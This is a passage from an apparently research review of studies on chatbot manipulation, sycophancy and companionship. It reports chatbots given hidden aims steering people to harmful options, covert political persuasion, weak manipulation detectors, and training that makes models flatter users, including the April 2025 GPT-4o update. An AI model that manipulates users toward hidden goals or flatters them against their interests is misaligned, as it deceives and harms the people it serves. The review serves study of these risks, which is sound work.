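| Health: switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

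The rows on switching cover only people who initially opposed the side that the AI or the cards favoured. Both versions of the AI changed far more of these people's minds than the cards did on finance and policy, but on health only the version told to manipulate changed more minds than the cards.

The chatbot had much less effect on what people did. Of the six commitments, only signing the petition and staking the bonus rose by more than chance could explain. The increase in staking is hard to interpret because participants put the money into whatever strategy they had settled on. A long talk about funds could make people more confident in their own plan, whether or not they agreed with the chatbot.

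The health results may understate how easily people can be manipulated about their health. The cards in that task, which were presented as reviews by other users, changed more minds than the cards on finance or policy. The chatbot was also worse on health than on the other topics. When it wasn't told to manipulate, it scored 2.78 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 4.06 on finance and 4.32 on policy, and participants found it repetitive. A more engaging chatbot might have sold more supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

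Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas seven of the 12 comparisons between the UK and the US showed no clear difference. On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to make commitments even though fewer of them became surer of their existing view. But these comparisons pooled people who had talked to the AI with people who had read the cards, so they don't show that the AI had a stronger effect on Indian participants.

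### Advice with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants choices that included bad options, whereas neither option in the supplement and fund tasks was clearly wrong. Each participant read three requests from an imaginary user and rated four possible answers to each, before and after at least ten turns of conversation with GPT-4o. In one request, the user wanted a fitness tracker within a set budget. One tracker met the need, one was available only to pre-order and might not exist, one cost more than the budget, and one looked cheap but needed a subscription that eventually took it over the limit. Other participants rated responses to emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend, where the harmful options were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

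A neutral version of the model was meant to help. One manipulative version had a hidden target among the harmful options, and a second had both a hidden target and a list of tactics from the psychological literature.

| Version of GPT-4o | Moved to a harmful option, financial | Moved to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden target | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden target and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

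The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures for two of the versions, 35.8% for the neutral one and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden target, but the gap is large either way. Even after talking to the neutral assistant, which was trying to help them, a sizeable minority moved to a harmful option.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. Their evidence is less direct than it sounds, because even the model without a list of textbook tactics had the participant's personality scores, received points for success and was told to consider the person's weaknesses. The result is better evidence that the list adds little, which fits the DeepMind finding that orders to manipulate often made no difference. In the financial task, the list may even have backfired. Of the people who talked to the model with the list, 28.9% mentioned signs of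 ulterior motives without being asked about them, compared with 13.2% for the model without it.

In the Sabour study's financial tasks, the manipulative chatbot increased harmful moves by about 33 points compared with a helpful assistant. In the DeepMind study, the manipulative chatbot increased switches between funds by about 30 points compared with one-sided cards. The similarity between these figures is partly a coincidence because the comparison groups differ. The 39-point difference between active persuasion and ordinary search in the book study measures a different effect, since those shoppers had no starting preference to give up and none of the books was a bad choice.

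### How well detectors predict influence

A company might try to control this kind of influence by scanning its chatbot's replies for manipulative tactics. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scans show how far people's beliefs move. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness, investing and data privacy. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user dependent on it, while others had a benign hidden aim or none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as the claim that companies generally act in users' best interests. Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting moves in either direction.

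The researchers then scored every conversation using methods from four earlier studies of manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the change in belief (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot had been, had a correlation of only 0.14.

Language models did better when they read the conversation and the first rating and then predicted the second. The correlation between their predictions and the actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The predictions are still not much use for judging a single conversation. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, missed by 14.3 points on average, while predicting no change for everyone would have missed by about 16. GPT-4o slightly underestimated how far people would move, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated it. Details of the participant's background and personality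 did not reliably improve the predictions.

The detectors may still be good at finding manipulative methods, which is their purpose whether or not those methods succeed. The measure of change also didn't account for direction, so it included people who moved away from the chatbot's hidden aim.

Some of the weak correlation may come from unreliable scoring. Akbulut and colleagues also found no consistent link between how often a model used manipulative tactics and how well it persuaded. In their published checks, the model that counted the tactics was right on about 95% of clear cases but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set. A count with that many errors would correlate weakly with almost any outcome, so certain tactics may work better than either study could show. Until the counts improve, a company that wants to know how much its chatbot influences people has to measure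 the effect on them directly.

### The chatbot's manner

An operator can also change a chatbot's tone without giving it a hidden aim. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, tested eight GPT-4o personalities, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The chatbot spent three minutes asking each of 360 participants to support a fictitious wildlife charity. Each participant then divided a virtual €10 between that charity and one they already favoured.

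Overall, the chatbot's personality made no clear difference to how people divided the money, but the pessimistic chatbots left people in a lower mood and less attached to the cause. People also rated these chatbots as less trustworthy and competent, yet tended to donate more after talking to them. Across the whole study, people who trusted the chatbot more were more generous, so the chatbots' pessimism seems to have raised donations in some other way, possibly by making people feel bad.

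A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings could miss this kind of pressure. Ratings failed in the opposite way in the financial part of the Sabour study, where 86.8% of participants found the chatbot with the hidden target helpful.

The lack of an overall effect on donations is only weak evidence that personality doesn't matter. In a separate check, fewer than a quarter of people recognised the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive, so that part of the design barely worked. The sample was large enough to detect medium effects but could easily have missed small ones. All participants talked to a chatbot, so the study also cannot show whether any personality raised more money than a plain written appeal would have.

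### Small stakes and missing participants

Participants in these experiments could lose at most a few dollars, usually from a bonus the researchers had just given them. People may be more careful with their wages. Before a large purchase, they can also read reviews, ask a friend or wait a day. But Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books, and the DeepMind researchers did not let people leave the browser window. The results probably overstate how easily a chatbot could sell someone a car. They are a better guide to small, quick purchases, which few people check.

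Other features of the experiments could have made the measured effects smaller than they would be in real use. Salvi and colleagues point out that they chose the sponsored books at random, while a real advertiser would match products to the people most likely to want them. Trust built over months of use could also strengthen the effect, as it might in politics, though repeated sales pitches could erode that trust.

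Ethical limits leave a larger gap in the evidence. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, and Shen and colleagues avoided subjects such as self-harm. Both decisions were right, but they left out the people and conversations in which manipulation could do the most harm. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people in distress are easier to manipulate than the healthy volunteers who took part, or how badly successful manipulation would hurt them.

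## Flattery by chatbots, its origin in training and its effects

The chatbots that promoted e-books and supplements had instructions to influence people. Chatbots can also flatter users without being told to, because developers train them partly on what people like. This sycophancy is hardest to spot in personal advice, where there is often no right answer to check the reply against.

### How approval turns into flattery

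Developers commonly post-train chatbots with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, so that the kind people prefer gets a higher score.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how far it drifts from its earlier behaviour.

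Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that sycophancy tended to increase with model size. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human comparisons of answers and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after allowing for truthfulness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explained mathematically how a mild preference among raters could become a strong habit in a chatbot, which neither earlier study had done.

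Suppose users show a chatbot their weak business plans, and half of its answers praise the plan while half point out the flaws. When raters compare one answer of each kind, they prefer the flattering one 55% of the time. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Here the difference is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.20β), where β is how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high scores.

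| Share of flattering answers before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 5 | After, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 3% | 7% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 45% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |

When β is 1, the chatbot that started at 50% flatters 55% of the time, matching the raters' preference. When β is 10, it flatters almost 90% of the time, although the raters only slightly preferred flattery. A chatbot that hardly ever flatters at first changes much less. This calculation assumes that all flattering answers get the same score and that training works perfectly, which it doesn't in practice.

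Training can reduce flattery even when a flattering answer has better than even odds against most critical answers. Suppose it wins 55% of the time against each of nine critical answers but only 5% of the time against a tenth, which is exceptionally useful. Its average log-odds of winning are then slightly below zero (−0.11), so light training would make flattery rarer.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with the models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot draft several replies and keep the highest-scoring one. This made agreement more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. Training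 on approval can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether raters prefer agreement or correction. Raters may favour agreement more when judging personal advice, since they have no clear error to mark down.

Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They have not tested this, but chatbot users do rate answers to their own prompts when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply.

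### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added those clicks to the training of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

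Several checks failed to stop the release. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare the results. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they relied on clicks and preferences, much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

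The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weight long-term satisfaction heavily and let users choose between several default personalities.

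This is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, and it gives no figures for how sycophantic the update was or how much each change contributed. The explanation is consistent with the mathematics, in which a weak preference for agreement grows once nothing in the reward offsets it.

### How often chatbots side with the user

The best-known reports of sycophancy concern chatbots that agreed with people's delusions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary advice instead. They gave 11 models three sets of prompts and measured how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

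- On 3,027 general requests for advice, models endorsed the user's actions "48% higher" than people did. The chart labels this as a difference from the human rate of 39%, so it probably means 48 percentage points, or about 87% of replies.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, models sided with the user 51% of the time. The human rate was zero because the researchers had picked only posts where the forum blamed the user.
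- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

Models endorse users less often than these figures suggest, because the first and third rates leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. On the Reddit posts, the models had to give a verdict without the explanation a real user would see. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint with the same title that the tests ran from March to August 2025, so the rates describe models that companies have since replaced.

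When a chatbot endorses a user's behaviour, the endorsement rarely looks like flattery. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that the behaviour was unconventional but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

### What one conversation does

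Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read an AI reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The table shows the ratings after approval minus those after disapproval.

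| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | +1.04 | −0.49 |

After a disapproving reply, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the imagined dispute, compared with 50% after an approving reply. Neither a friendly tone nor a label naming the source changed the effect on these judgements. Participants also rated the approving replies as better and were about 13% more willing to use that AI again, which gives companies a reason not to reduce sycophancy.

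The preprint shows that the disapproving chatbot in the live chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The one-point gap could therefore come from flattery, condemnation or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who felt no need to apologise may also have been right.

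A later experiment suggests that condemnation caused part of the effect. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic one did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams asked different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

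### Effects on friendships and family

That experiment supplemented five main studies with 3,075 Americans, in which Ibrahim and colleagues examined how agreeable advice affects people's relationships. Their neutral AI was a better comparison than a condemning one. GPT-4o wrote the neutral replies without being told to take sides, and a second pass removed any remaining affirming language.

The first study found that people want emotional support and reassurance from friends and family much more than from AI. In the second, a sycophantic AI gave more of both than a neutral one, but its practical advice seemed no better. In the third, people who had just talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

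The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. The researchers chose topics where easy approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship and neglecting sleep. By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask friends and family. Its members rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they spent about as much time with other people.

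The drop in satisfaction is evidence of harm, but it is weak because the drop was only a fifth of a standard deviation, on a measure the researchers had preregistered as exploratory. Of the four primary outcomes, only the preference for AI advice over human advice clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The sycophantic AI did not make people less humble about their opinions or more inclined to think themselves above average, nor did it make them feel less understood by other people.

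Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers could randomly assign which chatbot people used but not how well understood they felt.

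In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three styles, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. OpenAI's plan to offer a choice of personalities is therefore unlikely to reduce sycophancy by itself. People might choose differently after more than three exchanges, or if they knew that one chatbot had been told to agree with them.

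### Measuring sycophancy

Sycophancy is easiest to measure when a question has a right answer. A tester suggests a wrong answer, or asks "Are you sure?", and checks whether the model gives in. For personal advice, researchers compare the model's verdicts with people's, as Cheng and colleagues did, or ask raters to judge the conversation.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a questionnaire for such raters using three samples with 877 people in total. It has eight statements, each scored from 1 to 5, and the overall score is their average. The statements fall into three groups:

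- Uncritical agreement: the chatbot supports the user's viewpoint, does not disagree and does not question assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flatters excessively, seems eager to please and tries to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: it seems enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage with the user.

Chatbots instructed to agree and flatter scored 4.09 and 3.94 on the scale in two samples, while those instructed to challenge the user scored 2.70 and 2.92. Three language models also distinguished the two kinds of chatbot when using the scale to rate 838 conversations. The two kinds were easy to tell apart because their instructions made them very different.

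The sycophancy scale partly measures warmth. A chatbot that criticised a plan honestly but very enthusiastically would score 1 on six statements and 5 on two, for an average of 2, while one that did so without enthusiasm would average 1. Raters trusted excited chatbots more and obsequious ones less, so a single total can hide opposite effects on trust. Chatbots with higher sycophancy scores were also rated as more empathetic. Training a chatbot to score lower might therefore make it colder as well as more honest.

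Raters often disagree about how severe sycophancy is. In *FIGS* (2026), a test designed not to penalise empathy, trained raters gave a conversation exactly the same severity score only 53% to 55% of the time. Their sycophancy scores were within one point of each other on a four-point scale in 91.9% of cases, so they could evidently recognise sycophancy even when they disagreed about its severity.

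*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that its three raters agreed closely on whether an answer was sycophantic (kappa 0.87), but much less on how the model's reasoning had gone wrong (kappa 0.35 to 0.46). Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The raters also wrote the paper, so outsiders might agree less.

Ordinary mistakes add to the disagreement. Research assistants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) agreed 72.9% of the time about which considerations a conversation had raised. Two people who are each right 84% of the time would agree at about that rate if their mistakes were independent.

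Whether the rater is the person being flattered may matter most. Rehani and colleagues asked people to judge other people's conversations, and suspect that flattery is harder to notice when it is directed at you, because agreement with your own views seems reasonable. Cheng and colleagues' experiments support this, since participants described the approving AI as objective about as often as the disapproving one. If users can't recognize flattery, they can't filter it out through their thumbs-up ratings.

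These problems also limit the most direct remedy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the example of the business plans, a penalty of 0.20 would exactly cancel flattery's advantage. But the developer needs software that reliably detects such agreement, and a chatbot trained against a flawed detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

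### What the chatbot replaces

Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, an essay from about mid-2026, that whether sycophantic chatbots leave people worse off depends on what those people would have done otherwise. Even perfect measurement would therefore not settle the question. Someone who complains to a chatbot about a quarrel with a colleague might otherwise have complained to a spouse, who could be just as quick to take their side. The choice of comparison also matters in an experiment Tappin cites, where 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger online, while watching YouTube did not reduce it.

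The objection applies to most of the comparisons in these studies:

| Finding | Comparison | Would the chatbot replace this? |
|---|---|---|
| Models endorse users more often than people do | Reddit users and advice columnists | Sometimes, though many people would ask someone they know |
| Approval makes people feel more in the right | An AI that condemns the user | Almost never |
| Agreeable advice lowers social satisfaction | An AI with the affirming language removed | Only if the user would otherwise pick a more neutral chatbot |

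Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University also questioned the human baseline in a letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that they had chosen people with no stake in the dispute as the baseline because users often treat AI as a neutral outsider. They accept that any single baseline is imperfect and that friends and family might differ from AI either more or less than strangers do.

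The three-week trial came closest to the comparison that Tappin wants, because it had a fourth group that was not assigned a chatbot and carried on as usual. But that group took only the first and last surveys, and the main results compare the sycophantic AI's effect on social satisfaction only with the neutral AI's. The published scores were 5.51 for the sycophantic version and 5.70 for the neutral one. If people without a chatbot would have scored 5.4, both versions improved their users' social lives, the sycophantic one by less, but if they would have scored 5.9, both versions did harm.

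The objection is weaker when a company is choosing between two versions of its own product. In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to keep the new version of GPT-4o or restore the old one, and the right comparison for that decision is between the two chatbots. Tappin agrees that Cheng and colleagues' experiments were well designed to measure the effect of making a chatbot more or less sycophantic, but they can't show whether society would be better off without the chatbot.

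Courts may also have to choose a comparison. The EU's ban on manipulative AI covers techniques that lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. As Tappin points out, neither the AI Act nor the guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means without any chatbot or with a better-behaved version of the same chatbot.

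## Trials lasting several weeks

Most people who try a chatbot go back to it. Over weeks of use, its influence might build up through repetition and trust, or fade as the novelty wears off. A single conversation cannot show which happens, and it is too short to change how lonely people are, how much they depend on a chatbot or how often they see their friends.

Long trials have problems that a ten-minute survey mostly avoids. Participants drop out, and if the unhappy ones leave first, the chatbot will look safer than it is. Researchers usually pay people to keep chatting, so their use is only partly voluntary. When participants choose their own topics, the topic under study may rarely come up.

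### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues studied what would happen if a company quietly told its chatbot to promote a political view. They built their own chatbot platform, which had web search and voice and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, and 3,160 of those who did were active enough to enter the main trial.

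Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform through paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups for eight weeks:

- The control group (1,106 people) kept the ordinary chatbot.
- The covert group (1,422) got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone.
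- The open-conversation group (632) kept the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation during the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs and money. The chatbot had hidden instructions to wait for a natural opening and add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

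The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see UBI mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They therefore changed the platform for all three groups, putting an economics story at the top of its daily news digest and, a week later, adding suggestions to the home page for conversations about economic or financial topics. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

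| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Imaginary vote on a UBI of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.069. The one-point shift in the imaginary vote could easily be due to chance, and the weekly surveys showed no clear effect at any stage. Dropout probably doesn't explain the result, because 81% of each group answered the final survey.

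### How far low exposure explains the small effect

The figure of 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone assigned to the covert chatbot with everyone who was not, including people in the covert group who read nothing about UBI. Counting only the people who saw the arguments would have made the comparison less fair, because it would have selected those who talk most about jobs and money, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. But including people who never saw the arguments pulls the average towards zero.

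Dividing the effect by the difference in exposure corrects for this. The covert instructions raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. (This is lower than 60% partly because some replies mentioned UBI without taking that side.) If the instructions changed opinions only through those conversations, the effect on people who had such a conversation because of the instructions was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations.

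If the covert arguments had moved those people as much as the open conversation did, the effect across the whole group would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. Failure to reach people therefore explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the weak effect on the people who were reached explains the other factor of five.

Those people saw little argument about UBI. They had an average of about 2.7 conversations in which the chatbot argued its side, and the sentences naming UBI typically totaled 54 words per conversation. That is roughly 150 words over eight weeks, compared with 212 in the single open conversation, where UBI was the only topic.

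The timing of the measurements also favoured the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect immediately, while a covert argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose chats had offered a chance to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated covert effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. This comparison is only a rough guide, because when those chances arose depended on what people chose to discuss. If the effect of the open conversation faded as fast as the effects in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would be about 0.14 after a month, which is four times the covert effect rather than ten times. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

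It is less clear whether more mentions would have made the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier chats to predict how often they would give the chatbot an opening to persuade them. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded. This suggests that the message itself was weak, but it does not settle the matter. If persuasion rose in proportion to the number of conversations, the top and bottom thirds would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the trial could easily have missed.

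Hidden instructions can change users' opinions when the topic does come up. During the familiarisation period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had hidden instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The hidden instructions shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. About 0.10 of that remained after three weeks, and almost nothing after nine weeks.

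### Limits on covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracy. To have a large effect, a company's chatbot would have to argue openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. Even with the restrained version, the covert group was slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages.

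The trial tested one issue and one set of instructions, with at most one brief mention per conversation. Persuasion was easier than it would normally be because the issue was obscure and the researchers paid for conversations and encouraged people to talk about the economy. But the researchers did not train the models to persuade or give them slanted sources, and participants knew the study might expose them to persuasive material, all of which made persuasion harder. A company willing to take more risks could probably have a larger effect, and even the small effect in the trial could matter in a close election.

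How much low exposure protects people also depends on the subject. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, showing that only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. A shop's chatbot has more frequent opportunities to influence customers, because they come to ask about the shop's products. A companion app has even more, since its manner can affect the user in every conversation.

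### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its users to see how this affected them over time. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. The settings ranged from −1, for a cold, formal chatbot, to +1, for a very warm one that joked, described feelings and showed an interest in the relationship.

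The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 in this way and randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of them. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed emotional and personal matters or UK politics, and whether the chatbot could use earlier conversations.

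| Outcome (points out of 100 unless stated) | Friendly minus cold chatbot | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6, within chance |
| Helpful | +0.2, within chance | −4.3 |
| User feels understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| User relies on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| User plans to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 | −0.06 |

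The friendly chatbots became less appealing with time. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet attachment, measured by participants' ratings of how sad they felt each week when the conversations ended, grew over the month for all versions, and slightly faster for the friendly ones. The friendly chatbots raised the sadness rating by 6 points on average.

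Kirk and colleagues compare this to research on addiction, which distinguishes liking something from wanting it. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. About 25% would fit that description if both ratings drifted up or down at random, so the share is not alarming by itself. The randomised comparison is better evidence. One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly chatbot rather than a cold one. When the friendly chatbot also discussed emotional matters, there was one additional person for every 11. The classification describes trends in survey answers, so it is not a diagnosis of dependence.

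Attachment peaked at a moderately friendly setting of 0.5, and the friendliest version put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would be at about 0.28 on the same scale, so ordinary chatbots may already be fairly close to the setting that produces the most attachment. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations would tend to move them closer to it, because people like a friendly chatbot most at first.

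The friendly chatbots improved people's mood a little just after each conversation, but made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health after a month. The confidence intervals rule out average effects of more than about 0.05 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.10 on social health. This is fairly strong evidence that using a friendly chatbot rather than a cold one for a few minutes a day neither helps nor harms the average adult much within a month. It is only weak evidence about people in crisis or those who chat for hours.

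People who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that they missed out on a benefit rather than suffered harm. They base this on a separate trial, in which 1,506 people had a single session at the start of the month. Those who discussed politics every weekday finished in better emotional health than that group, while those who discussed emotions finished at about the same level. This comparison is weaker than those in the table because the researchers did not assign people at random between the two trials. The same limitation applies to the finding that people were about twice as likely to say an optional goodbye to the chatbot after a month as after a single session.

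### Companion apps, loneliness and heavy use

Everyone in Kirk and colleagues' trials talked to a chatbot, so the results cannot show whether using one is better than not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) made that comparison. It randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no clear overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but a trial this small could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

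Guingrich and Graziano still see cause for concern. Participants who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. These are correlations, because the researchers could not randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed. Their main measure also did not distinguish good effects from bad, so someone who said Replika had greatly helped their friendships got the same score as someone who said it had greatly harmed them.

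MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in 2025 that compared different kinds of chatbot use. As Guingrich and Graziano point out, the trial had no group without a chatbot. Its best-known result is that the heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so it's unclear whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people chat more. Heavy users of AI also differ from other people before a trial begins. In a survey that Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, heavy users were 11 times more likely than others to have used AI for companionship or emotional support.

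Randomising the amount of use would avoid this problem. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (a regression estimate of −0.10, p = 0.03), saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI (−0.16, p = 0.02).

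Companionship is an unlikely explanation, since 84% of participants said they used AI mostly for productivity. In written answers, they described asking other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to a chatbot. This is some evidence on Tappin's question about what a chatbot replaces, since for these participants it had partly replaced contact with other people.

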